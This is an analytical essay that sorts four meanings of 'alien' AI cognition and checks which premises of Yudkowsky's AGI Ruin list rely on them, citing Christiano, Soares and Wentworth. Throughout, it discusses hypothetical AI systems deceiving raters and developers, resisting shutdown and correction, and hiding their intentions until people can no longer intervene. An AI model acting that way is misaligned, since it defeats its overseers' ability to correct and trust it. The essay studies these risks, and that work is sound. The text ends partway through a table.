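# Senses in which AI cognition could be called alien

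## The 2022 argument and four meanings of "alien"

Writers on AI risk often call AI systems alien, and others reply that the systems have turned out rather humanlike. One of the best-known statements of the alien view is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first people to work on the problem. In item 33, he writes that the AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" and that it is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He adds that nobody knows what GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, is thinking, both because people cannot read its internals and because the contents are very likely so strange that they would not translate well into human thinking even if people could read them.

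In item 33, Yudkowsky writes about thoughts, concepts and thinking, not about what the AI wants. He discusses goals elsewhere, mostly in items 16 to 24, and lists item 33 among the reasons why looking inside an AI will not save anyone. But the phrase "utterly alien" is memorable, and easy to misremember as a remark about motives.

### The machines and the list

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values, measures how far the network's outputs are from some target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the result as "grown more than designed".

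A language model is a neural network. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word in a vast body of text, nearly all of it written by people. In post-training, they adjust the same weights further, using instructions, ratings of the model's answers and tasks with checkable results, until the model behaves like a useful assistant. Interpretability researchers try to find out what goes on inside the network. They record its activations (the numbers that pass through it as it handles an input), look for patterns that correlate with a particular meaning, and alter those patterns to see how the output changes.

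Yudkowsky is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that are not limited to human ability. His 2022 list sets a low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that carries out some world-changing piece of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks present techniques are not on course to deliver even that. He does think the problem can be solved, and he supposes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in about six months. But in his view, people must succeed on the first try at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure there would leave nobody to try again. They must also do the training on systems too weak to be dangerous, so any good behaviour it produces must carry over to much more capable systems in circumstances the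 training never included. How much of this argument depends on item 33 is a separate question.

### Four senses

Item 33 conflates a claim about concepts with a claim about thinking, and other writers use "alien" differently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the word is applied to systems with an unfamiliar profile of abilities, to possible agents with inscrutable goals, and to scientific ideas that people would be unlikely to think of but could understand once stated. If the question is whether AI is dangerous, it is better to sort the uses by what would have to be true of the machine. This gives four claims, each of which needs its own kind of test.

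An *alien representation* is an internal distinction that a system uses and that has no adequate counterpart among human concepts. People distinguish dogs from other animals, for example, while a network might sort its inputs by a property that no person has ever singled out. The system must use the distinction, because one can divide a network's internal states in countless arbitrary ways that have no effect on what it does. A test follows from a procedure that Pierucci and colleagues propose, in which researchers find a pattern of activity that recurs across many inputs, intervene on it to check that the output changes in a regular way, and then try to say what it represents. If the pattern and its effects are stable but every description of it fails, the pattern is a candidate for an alien representation. It remains only a candidate for some time, because the descriptions may have failed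 for lack of effort or imagination rather than lack of concepts.

An *alien algorithm* reaches an answer by a different procedure from the one people use, whatever concepts it works on. To detect one, researchers reconstruct the machine's steps and compare them with the steps people take. This requires knowing both procedures, and psychologists do not always know the human one. Correct answers do not reveal which procedure was used, because many procedures produce them, but errors and delays can provide a little evidence. For example, a child who adds in columns slows down when there are many digits to carry, so a machine whose errors and delays follow another pattern is probably using a different procedure.

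*Alien generalization* is behaviour on new inputs that differs from what a person who had learned the same examples would do. For example, a network trained to recognize cows from photographs of cows in fields might fail to recognize a cow on a beach. A child shown the same photographs would recognize it easily, but the child has also seen much else, so it is hard in practice to give both the same examples. The test is to deliberately create a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters later. This means giving people and the machine the same examples, then comparing their responses to new cases. The test requires no access to the machine's internals, but it needs human answers because a mistake that people also make is not evidence of alien generalization. Melanie Mitchell (2025), a researcher on abstraction and analogy,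 comes close to this sense in the abstract of her talk *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, which describes systems that beat people on many benchmarks but still struggle "in unhumanlike ways" on real tasks that call for the same abilities.

An *alien goal* is something a system pursues for its own sake that people neither intended nor would recognize as a human motive. Joe Carlsmith discusses such goals in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, where he describes the worry that training will leave AIs with "strange, inhuman drives". Alien goals are a kind of *unintended goal*, which is any goal the developers did not want, whether or not a person might have it. To test for an alien goal, researchers first put the system in situations where rival guesses about its goal predict different actions. They watch which outcome it works towards, whether it finds another route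 when they block the usual one, and whether it keeps going when the outcome no longer brings it anything further. They then ask whether a human could want that outcome for its own sake. The first step is less reliable than it looks, because Yudkowsky argues in item 31 that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead observers, and a test of its goals is a likely occasion for this.

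### What a system computes and how it computes it

The easiest way to distinguish an odd algorithm from odd behaviour is to use the three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982). The levels apply to any device that processes information, and Marr illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The top level describes what a cash register does and why. The register adds because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, two piles paid for separately should cost the same as one combined pile, and buying an item and then returning it for a refund should leave the total unchanged. Marr points out that these conditions are enough to define addition. The middle level describes how the register adds, including the notation it uses for numbers and the procedure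 it follows. The bottom level describes the physical parts, such as wires and transistors. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the register, despite being made of different materials.

Each level of analysis leaves much open at the level below. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on levels of analysis, gives the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. One system might calculate every expected value and compare them. Another might take the option that has the highest value in the most likely case, and a third might sample a few possible outcomes and average them. In many situations an observer could not tell the three apart. But the shortcuts are only approximations, and they would eventually pick a different option from the full calculation, which is one way a difference in algorithm can show up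 in behaviour.

Alien generalization belongs at Marr's top level. A person and a machine agree on the examples but compute different functions over the whole range of inputs. An alien algorithm belongs at the middle level, and it can produce the same answers as a human one. But if two systems have the same information and still give different answers, something in how they work must differ.

Alien representation also belongs at the middle level, because Marr left questions about kinds of representation to the level of the algorithm (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015, *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*). Representation and algorithm are still worth distinguishing, because either can change without the other. One notation often allows several procedures, and the child's column method works as well on 100101 as on 37, the same number written in binary and in decimal.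 The choice of notation affects which properties are easy to see. In decimal one sees at a glance whether a number is a power of ten, and in binary whether it is a power of two.

This scheme does not include goals in the ordinary sense. Marr uses the phrase "the goal of the computation" at his top level, but he means what the device is for, and a cash register has a goal of that kind without wanting anything.

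### Cases where the senses come apart

A laptop doing arithmetic is alien in only one of the four senses, its algorithm. It adds more or less as a child does, but in binary. It subtracts by adding, which few people would think to do. To take 5 from 9 in four binary digits, it flips every digit of 0101 to get 1010, adds one to get 1011, adds that to 1001, and drops the extra digit on the left, leaving 0100, which is four. But it uses the same numbers as people and gets the same answers, and it has no wishes that could be alien.

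A swindler is hostile to his victim, but nothing about him is alien. He wants money, which is a familiar aim. He must share his victim's concepts to tell a convincing lie. He reasons as other people do, and he applies the lessons of one fraud to the next as any clever person would. An AI that had picked up the same aim would have an unintended goal and might be very dangerous, but it would not be alien in any of the four senses.

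The paperclip maximizer, an old thought experiment, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. No human has that goal. Yet the essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, on a University of Chicago site about existential risk, observes that such a machine's model of the world must include paperclips, because its goal refers to them. This alien goal therefore requires a concept that humans already have.

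### Opacity, ability and origin

Yudkowsky treats opacity and alienness as separate problems. In item 25, he says that nobody knows what is going on inside "giant inscrutable matrices", and that pictures of where a network directs its attention do not show whether it was planning to kill people. In item 33, he adds that the contents would still be strange if they could be read. A letter in an unbroken cipher is opaque, but its contents may be ordinary. Similarly, the difficulty of reading a network is poor evidence that its concepts are alien. Conversely, Pierucci and colleagues describe a case in which researchers know where a representation occurs, can measure when it is active and can say what happens when they change it, but still cannot state what it represents. Better instruments would remove the problem in item 25 but might leave the one in item 33. The two items are also in some tension,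 because the question of whether the machine was planning to kill anyone is framed in human terms and has a straightforward answer only if something in the machine corresponds to planning.

Superhuman ability is different again. In items 28 and 30, Yudkowsky describes a machine that examines options people never examine and works out facts they do not know. In item 36, he gives the example of people in the thirteenth century who could look at a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because the design uses laws of nature that nobody has told them about. They could have learned those laws. These items all concern how much the machine knows and can do, which varies separately from how strange it is. GPT-3, the one system item 33 names, was weak at most things by human standards, whereas a person who thought a thousand times faster than everyone else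 would be superhuman but not alien.

The two may still tend to occur together in some subjects. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an AI past the human level would very likely invent new concepts in mathematics and fundamental physics, since better concepts are a large part of how people got better at physics. New concepts are much less likely for everyday things, it argues, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. This argument is not based on experiments, but it gives a reason to expect more strangeness in some subjects than in others.

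Some people use "alien" mainly to mean that AI is new, or that it did not come about as people did. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, compared the arrival of ChatGPT to that of a space alien in a 2023 passage that appears in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. His alien communicates in an eerily human way, so he can hardly have meant that nothing about it was familiar. In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki calls machine intelligence alien because it comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence and because it is overtaking people on more and more dimensions. He infers from the different process only that one cannot assume a machine adheres to human principles by default or generalizes from them as a person would.

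That removes an assumption without establishing its opposite. The child and the cash register got their arithmetic in very different ways but may add in the same way. Language models are also trained on more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, which is why Pierucci and colleagues expect their categories to overlap substantially with human ones. A foreign origin is therefore rather weak evidence for any of the four claims, though it is a good reason to test them all.

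### Degrees

Each of the four senses comes in degrees. Some representations are merely unfamiliar. In an example from Pierucci and colleagues, Russian speakers must distinguish lighter blue (*goluboy*) from darker blue (*siniy*), while English uses "blue" for both. An English speaker can learn the distinction in a minute or so. Other concepts translate only with effort. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a present-day physicist who takes electronics back to the year 500 and tries to explain how they work. He would find this very hard, though a patient pupil could presumably understand after years of teaching. The most alien concepts would be distinctions that no amount of teaching could convey. Whether language models contain any is an open empirical question.

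The same scale applies to algorithms and generalization with small changes. Subtraction by adding takes a few sentences to explain. A researcher might need months to follow a procedure inside a large network, and some procedures may have no description short enough for anyone to keep in mind. Odd generalization may produce mistakes that people can learn to predict, or mistakes that nobody can predict without trying each case.

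A goal can be strange without being hard to translate. Maximizing paperclips is very unlike human motives, but we can state it in one short sentence. A goal would be hard to translate only if the system used an alien representation to pick out what it pursued.

Yudkowsky's wording in item 33 is near the far end of the scale, but perhaps not at it. He writes that nothing in GPT-3 would "translate well", and "well" leaves room for a slow and clumsy translation. So his claim does not strictly require concepts beyond human reach, and a researcher who explained one strange concept after a year's work would not have refuted it. But the claim covers the machine's contents as a whole. One system could be humanlike about dogs and very strange about quantum mechanics, and if a network's concepts were ordinary for most of the subjects it deals with, that would count against "utterly alien", however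 exotic the rest were.

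## Which meanings the 2022 argument depends on

Item 33 is one of 43 entries, so much of the list might stand without it. To find out, this section breaks the argument into premises, supposes that AI is not alien in one of the four senses, and checks which premises fail. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) also goes through the list piece by piece, but it records how far eight members of that team agreed with the arguments, partly to work out which ones worried them most.

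### The argument in nine premises

In the first nine items of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that AI will pass human ability, that somebody will build it even if others hold back, and that people will get only one try at controlling it. The technical case about alignment starts at item 10. Items 10 to 33 come down to nine premises:

1. Shift (items 10–15). Developers must train a system while it is too weak to be dangerous, so its good behaviour has to carry over to very different conditions, where new problems will appear.
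2. Goals (items 16–17). Training a system to score well on some target does not make it want that target, and nobody knows how to put a chosen goal into a system or check that it is there.
3. Signals (items 18–20). Training relies on ratings and sensor readings, which do not single out what people want.
4. Asymmetry (items 21–22). A system's abilities carry over to new conditions better than its good behaviour does.
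5. Correction (items 23–24). Capable systems tend to resist correction, and goals good enough to make correction unnecessary are too complicated to teach on the first try.
6. Inspection (items 25–27). Nobody can read what a network is thinking, and reading it would not by itself give anyone a safe one.
7. Outputs (items 28–31). People cannot judge a powerful system by checking its plans or watching its behaviour.
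8. Imitation (item 32). Copying human words does not produce a powerful system that thinks as people do.
9. Translation (item 33). Even if people could read the system's contents, those contents would not translate well into human thinking.

If the first five premises hold, developers will not control what a powerful AI pursues. The other four rule out ways of noticing the problem or getting around it. The nine premises leave open whether uncontrolled goals would lead to everyone's death. For that step, Yudkowsky relies on two ideas that he takes for granted in his preamble. Orthogonality is the idea that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

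An AI that is not alien in one sense is humanlike in that sense, and many humanlike traits are bad. For example, an AI without alien goals would have motives that a person might have, but those could be a swindler's motives.

### What happens in new conditions

Items 10 to 15 are about the gap between training and use. Developers cannot train a dangerous system to behave well by letting it act and penalizing it whenever it kills someone (item 10), and a million failed attempts at a task like building nanotechnology would be too expensive (item 11). So both the system's abilities and its good behaviour must carry over from safer and cheaper tasks. An increase in intelligence also changes the conditions, because it gives the system new options (item 12).

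Yudkowsky argues that some problems will show up only at dangerous levels of capability. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half the problems of superintelligence will first appear after this one (item 13). Overpowering the programmers becomes a real option only when the system expects to succeed (item 14). And if abilities grow quickly, many safeguards could fail at about the same time (item 15).

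All of this depends on behaviour changing when conditions change, but people may easily understand the change. A clerk who is honest while auditors are in the building and steals once they leave is responding to a distribution shift, and the motive is familiar. Yudkowsky's own example in item 15 is the human species. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and for a long time human behaviour served that end fairly well. Then, late in the growth of human abilities, a burst of new technology included contraception, and the same behaviour stopped having that result. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate about this analogy, adds that people created the new conditions themselves, by inventing things their ancestors could not have chosen, such as ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. An AI that invents things would likewise keep changing its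 own conditions, however humanlike it was.

The argument would still be stronger if machines generalized in alien ways, because developers could predict many of a humanlike learner's failures by asking what a person would do in the same position. Yudkowsky expects that training against a simulated takeover in a toy setting would produce only local patches, which would break in a superintelligence "thinking very different thoughts" (item 14). The thoughts differ from those of the weaker system that was trained, and he does not say there that they also differ from a person's. A learner that generalized as people do might conclude from the toy setting that betrayal is wrong, but it would be just as human to conclude that betrayal is unwise while the programmers are watching.

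The main objection to this premise has little to do with strangeness. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the list later in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises. He also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance. In his view, if they solve it they can move on to the later problems, and if they fail they die and those problems make no difference. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the size of the gap and how much people can learn before crossing it. People might survive a small gap with a fairly strange system, yet die crossing a large one with a fairly human system.

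### Goals that nobody chose

Evolution is also Yudkowsky's main evidence for item 16. Natural selection optimized humans for a simple, exact standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well they spread their genes, counting copies in relatives. Yet people want good food, sex, company and interesting work, and don't try to maximize their fitness. In Yudkowsky's terms, the outer process optimized for fitness but produced minds that wanted other things.

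This example can support only a claim about unintended goals. The goals people ended up with are the ones most familiar to us. If training an AI went the same way, the system would want things its developers had not chosen, but the example doesn't show how strange those things would be.

In item 17, Yudkowsky explains why developers would not notice. Training scores outward behaviour, so two systems that behave alike get the same score whatever they want. Christiano agrees with this part, writing that above some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would lead to good scores, because scoring well is how a system keeps its influence over the world. A system that wanted money and one that wanted paperclips would both have this reason to score well, so training favours neither the ordinary motive nor the strange one.

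The signals premise doesn't depend on AI cognition being strange either. When people give the reward, a system can raise it by doing what they want or by deceiving or replacing them (item 18). More generally, training can shape how a system responds to its sense data, but nobody knows how to aim the system at the things in the world that the data are about (item 19). In Yudkowsky's webcam example, no rule about the picture can guarantee that all is well outside the frame. Christiano agrees that there is probably no physical reward system that anyone would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI maximize.

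Alien representation makes item 19 somewhat harder to answer, because developers cannot aim a system at a concept of human welfare that it does not have. Even if the system has the concept, they still need a way to aim the system at it.

Item 20, by contrast, works better with a machine that understands human psychology well. Yudkowsky observes that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so the best theory of their ratings also predicts the mistakes. A system that maximizes ratings will exploit these mistakes, which it can do only if its picture of human psychology is accurate.

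Premises 2 and 3 don't depend on the AI's goals being alien. An AI that wanted approval or control would fit them as well as the paperclip maximizer does. But if we removed unintended goals of every kind, developers would get the goals they asked for, and most of the argument would fail.

Christiano objects to the evolution analogy and prefers to compare training with animal breeding, because developers can deliberately shape what they get. If people bred humans to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown even with imperfect values), he thinks they would quite likely succeed across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he expects it to break down only far beyond present human abilities. If he is right, developers have more control over goals than Yudkowsky allows, but the goals they failed to control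 might still not be humanlike.

The correction premise depends on very little alienness. In item 23, Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. It has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can't fetch coffee if it is dead, whatever kind of coffee it is after. He says in item 24 that training a capable system to accept shutdown anyway is like training a system that understands arithmetic to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222. The system may learn the exception, but the exception is likely to fail on new problems. This argument is about competence and also works for human goals, since a soldier with a mission has a reason to stay alive too.

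The alternative in item 24 is to build an AI that needs no correction because it wants what people would want if they knew more and thought further. Yudkowsky rules this out for a first attempt because such a goal is "too weird and complicated" to teach. How hard it is to teach depends on what the system already knows. If the system had already formed a good concept of human values, someone would only need to pick that concept out; otherwise the system would have to build it from parts. Alien representation therefore strengthens the premise that the goal is too hard to teach, though Yudkowsky does not appeal to it.

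### Why beliefs converge and goals do not

Items 21 and 22 contain Yudkowsky's most general reason for expecting alignment to fail. Questions such as what the environment is like, how to find out about it, and which actions have which effects have something like a single answer, or a small group of answers. If a system predicts that a bridge will hold and the bridge collapses, the prediction gets a bad score, and training adjusts whatever produced it. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality hits back". But a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every training case and departs from them elsewhere gets a perfect score in training, so training doesn't correct it.

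In item 22, he adds that complicated thinking machines work because of a relatively simple core structure. He says this is why general intelligence exists, instead of many unrelated special-purpose tricks, and why people who evolved on the savannah could walk on the Moon. He sees no comparably simple core of alignment that training would be likely to find, so he concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment once they start to generalize far.

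His colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives a fuller account of how this would happen. He compares good reasoning to a well into which a system tends to slide. Many kinds of training push it that way, because they all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. But good reasoning leaves open what the system is trying to achieve, and no second well draws its goals towards what the developers want.

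Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in games and simulations to follow goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training seems to work. Then one system's abilities begin to work far outside anything it trained on, which he calls a "sharp left turn". The training that stopped the system from convincing itself that bad outcomes were unlikely still works, because avoiding that mistake is part of reasoning well. But the training that got it to accept shutdown stops working, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals.

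The story does not require the AI systems to have strange concepts. OpenMind's systems understand moral questions, and Soares says in advance that such understanding is not much evidence that alignment is easy. He compares the systems to an animal that has learned to follow human cues. A chimpanzee follows them better than a squirrel does, but that does not make an intelligent chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. Soares uses "alien" only once, in passing, to describe some of the habits that training might leave behind.

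If people and machines both have their beliefs corrected by the same world, though, their beliefs should become more alike. And if one simple core explains general intelligence, people and capable machines presumably share it. So items 21 and 22 seem to imply that people and machines will converge in their knowledge of the world and their broad methods of reasoning. Item 33 seems to imply the opposite, since it describes something "utterly alien".

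The two are not strictly contradictory, because two systems can get the same answers in different terms, just as addition gives the same result in binary and decimal. Testing against reality exposes wrong predictions, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliar variables that yield right ones. Commenters on a 2024 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth discuss an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields, which are among the most basic entities in physics. It would predict human behaviour perfectly but have no category for "human", so its beliefs would satisfy item 21 and its concepts item 33.

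But nobody could run such a machine, because simulating even a small object at that level takes far too much computation. Any system people could build would need shortcuts, and it is much less clear that there are many equally good sets of shortcuts. Researchers can measure whether real networks learn similar ones.

One might also argue that people are themselves far from the right answers. Soares thinks humans are much better than chimpanzees at many things but not especially good reasoners by an absolute standard. A superhuman system could then get closer to the right answers than people have. This is a respectable defence of item 33 for fundamental physics, but it works less well for bridges and dogs, where people's answers are already quite good.

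Item 33 describes GPT-3, a weak system that could have had strange contents because training had not yet corrected them very thoroughly against reality. But this explanation implies that the strangeness should fade as systems improve, so it doesn't help an argument about powerful systems either.

Items 21 and 22 predict convergence only up to a point, because the world corrects some mistakes much more reliably than others. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contrasts chess and formal proof, where a program can supply perfect verdicts, with moral philosophy and military strategy, where nothing can. The review attributes human progress to a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the coherent ones, and build on them. This method worked for seventeenth-century physics and works for biotechnology now. In subjects with few clear verdicts, selection depends more on people's sense of what is plausible,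 so a machine with a different sense of plausibility could reach different conclusions.

On balance, items 21 and 22 are a reason to doubt the sweeping version of item 33 wherever evidence firmly corrects errors. The argument also depends on them much more than on item 33. Yudkowsky needs them for his general explanation of why training produces able systems with the wrong goals. He could give up item 33 and keep that explanation, but an appeal to strange concepts could not replace it.

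### Reading, checking and imitating

Alien representations matter most in the items about looking inside the machine. Better instruments could settle whether the system was planning to kill people (item 25) only if something in the machine corresponds to such a plan. An alien algorithm would make this harder, because researchers would also have to follow unfamiliar steps.

The rest of the inspection premise holds even if the AI thinks in human concepts. If researchers found that a medium-strength system was plotting murder, they still wouldn't know how to build a strong system that wasn't plotting it, and a less careful company might go ahead anyway (item 26). Using their detector in training would partly improve the system's thoughts and partly improve its ability to hide them (item 27).

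Items 28 to 30 are about superhuman ability, which produces plans whose effects people cannot trace. Item 31 is about deception, which requires the system to know what its observers expect. None of this is alien, although odd generalization would make good behaviour in familiar test cases weaker evidence of good behaviour in new ones.

Instead of reading the system, developers could train it to report honestly what it knows. Christiano lists ten difficulties with this in a footnote, and two of them lead to the same result. If the system already has a good model of people, training can easily adapt that model to predict what a person would say, mistakes included. If the system's own model of the world is very complex and alien, learning from scratch what a person would say is still simpler than learning how its own concepts correspond to human ones. In both cases the system reports what people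 would believe, which may differ from what it knows. The difficulty therefore remains when we remove alien representation from the argument, but it arises in a different way.

The imitation premise is the one that depends on alien algorithms. In item 32, Yudkowsky argues that words record only the surface of human thought, and that no dataset captures the processes underneath. He concludes that a system that only imitates the words will be weak, and that a powerful one must contain something that figures out how people think, at which point it no longer thinks as they do. Such a system might share every human concept and still fit this description. But item 32 would be false if language models picked up human ways of reasoning along with human words.

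Christiano finds item 32 fairly plausible but far from obvious. He thought the previous five years of language models had raised to perhaps 50-50 the chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI began to transform the world. He also thinks Yudkowsky is "wildly overconfident" that AI will be very alien. He argues that even if language is a shallow shadow of thought, a system might learn much of how to think by predicting people, because the feedback comes so quickly. It might also, he says, do science by an explicit process that human scientists would recognize, even if its mind were otherwise quite different from theirs.

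Christiano nevertheless thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity. His reasons are close to premises 2 and 3. He thinks that even if an AI imitated examples of what someone trying to be nice would do, it would be more likely to model the process that produced them, and so know what niceness is without being nice, than to acquire a general habit of niceness. His position is some evidence that one can drop item 33 and stay seriously worried, though he is considerably more hopeful than Yudkowsky overall.

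### Wentworth's rival reading

John Wentworth gives item 33 a much larger role. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he looks for the "delta" between himself and Yudkowsky, meaning one small difference in belief that would explain most of their other differences. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he quotes item 33 as the clearest statement of that rejection.

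The hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes some ways of summarizing it more useful than others, so very different minds will end up with many of the same concepts. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a balloon have almost no effect on anything a metre away, but the balloon's pressure and temperature do. Any mind that deals with balloons and cannot track every molecule therefore has a reason to think about pressure. If the same is true of trees, people and companies, then most human concepts will have fairly short and accurate translations into a powerful AI's ontology, meaning the basic categories in which it describes the world. The hypothesis is only about how the AI represents the world and does not predict what it will want.

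Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold, but he works out what would follow if it failed completely. In his scenario, people build superhuman, goal-pursuing agents so powerful that people have no bargaining power except insofar as the agents are aligned. Human concepts can't be translated faithfully into the agents' ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside an agent. Then nobody can give an agent human values, because there is no way to state them in its terms. It cannot reliably follow instructions either, since these consist of human concepts.

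If such an agent cares about keeping humans around, it cares about its own version of "humans", and it will replace the existing ones with something that fits that version and takes fewer resources. Interpretability offers only rough correlations, and better tools would not fix this. Corrigibility is also ruled out, unless it is such a natural concept that even a very alien mind would have it. The agents would understand all this, so they would have a reason to hide their long-term intentions until people could no longer interfere.

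Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. In the more realistic case, a translation exists but is very long, and developers would need great precision to get it into the system. In worlds where natural abstraction basically fails, he thinks a 99 percent probability of doom is reasonable. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

This is a real argument from alien representation to catastrophe, and it is simpler than the one in the list. If a goal refers to something that has no place in a system's ontology, no training method can give the system that goal. But Wentworth's argument shows at most that alien representation would be enough for disaster, given very powerful agents, not that Yudkowsky's argument depends on it. Wentworth himself writes that Yudkowsky expects easier problems to kill everyone before the translation problem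 could. He also says that the framing is his own and not an attempt to reproduce Yudkowsky's.

The list gives Wentworth's reading only modest support. Yudkowsky puts item 33 near the end of the technical part, under transparency, and he doesn't refer to alien concepts anywhere in items 10 to 24. The complexity of human values in item 24 and the difficulty of aiming in item 19 fit Wentworth's version and are probably the best textual evidence for it. But even in those items, if a system had all the right concepts, developers would still have to connect its goals to them.

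The hypothesis is unsettled. *The Plan 2025 Update*, on research into natural abstraction, leaves open whether the usual format of high-level descriptions is fully general, and whether anyone can prove that it is. It suggests that the format may reflect human limits. People cannot keep track of many interacting causes, so nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. They run a simulation or look it up. If this is right, descriptions that no person would bother with could be useful to a machine with a much larger working memory.

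### What Yudkowsky expects to match

Yudkowsky replied in the comments the day after Wentworth's post appeared, and his view there is more nuanced than in item 33. He expects an AI's ontology to have noticeable similarities to the human one where it is purely about predicting the natural world, and he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects the match to get worse for concepts about actions and affordances (what one can do with things).

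He thinks the largest differences will be in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the internals of whoever is using them as well as on facts about the environment. His example is "easy to understand". Whether a person finds something easy depends on how much effort it takes, and an AI might not have effort in that sense. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. But he allows that the concept may be general enough for a mapping to exist after all.

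He says corrigibility and human values are both heavily reflective. If so, the concepts most likely to be missing are the ones developers most need, and an alien goal could be easier to represent than a human one. One commenter imagines a robot that minimizes the amount of blue stuff in the universe. This goal hardly involves the robot's own internals, whereas many human values are about people's own feelings and having control over their own lives.

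Reflective concepts are not always easy to identify. One commenter classes "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another objects to "marriage". After a couple's legal divorce and Catholic annulment, a priest might say that they had never married, while this second commenter would say that they had, and the difference seems to lie in the people judging.

A stronger objection is that human reflective concepts are part of an AI's environment. What people find easy to understand is a fact about people, and a system that has to predict what they write or do will be less accurate if it gets this wrong. One commenter argues on these grounds that efficient models of human behaviour will contain human values as fairly explicit variables. Items 20 and 21 suggest the same thing, since human ratings are among the things a system learns to predict. The commenter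 adds that there is little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the values it represents. The likely result is therefore a system that has the concept of human values and uses it to predict people, but does not care about those values.

The quantum-field machine is meant to show why this might still not be enough. Another commenter asks why it matters whether the machine uses human concepts, if it can do everything a machine with those concepts can do. The reply is that the machine's goal is also represented in its own concepts. Suppose someone tells it to run a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. While a person is there to approve or object, the machine can accurately predict their response. When nobody is watching, it must rely on some internal stand-in for "what people would accept". That stand-in matched real people during training, but in an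 ontology without people there is no reason for it to keep matching them.

This connects two otherwise separate senses, because the alien representation does harm by causing the goal to generalize in a way that no person would intend. The link is plausible, but it depends on the stand-in being poor. A commenter points out that a machine trained to predict a philosopher's book would have had constant practice inferring human opinions from its physics, and might do this well for an absent philosopher.

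There is also a limit to how alien a dangerous machine can be. Another commenter argues that a system with no access to human concepts could not learn physics from human books. It would have to redo the experiments, which would take years, and it would be poor at manipulating people in the meantime. The quantum-field machine avoids this problem only because it has an impossible amount of computing power. A realistic AI that deceives its raters, as items 18 and 31 require, must model human beliefs fairly well. The most extreme form of item 33 therefore makes some of the other items harder to believe.

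One commenter notes how much the reply differs from the list, and is unsure whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind, since he does not say so. A quick comment and a self-described rant are both imperfect guides to what someone thinks, but the milder view fits much better with items 21 and 22, since reality corrects beliefs about electrons more than it constrains what counts as easy.

At the end of his reply, Yudkowsky writes that "entirely separately" he doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even if the AI's ontology contains an adequate and fairly compact version of that direction. He guesses that more of the disagreement lies there. This is the most direct evidence about which premises he relies on. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the AI has the concept, and still expects the attempt to point the AI at it to fail.

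Wentworth doubts that this is where they differ, because he does not expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either. His hopes depend on other techniques, such as Retargeting the Search, in which researchers would find the part of a trained system that searches for plans and give it a new target. This would work only if the system contained a representation of the target, which is why natural abstraction matters so much to Wentworth. It matters less to Yudkowsky, who does not think anyone has a reliable way to aim an AI at such a representation.

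The table below gives the results of the deletion test. A sense is "needed" if the premise fails without it, and "helpful" if it makes the premise stronger or harder to rebut. Alien goals are irrelevant to every premise, because the premises about goals work equally well with a familiar but unintended goal.

| Premise | Alien representation | Alien algorithm | Alien generalization | Alien goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
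| Shift (10–15) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful | Irrelevant |
| Goals (16–17) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Signals (18–20) | Helpful for 19, unhelpful for 20 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
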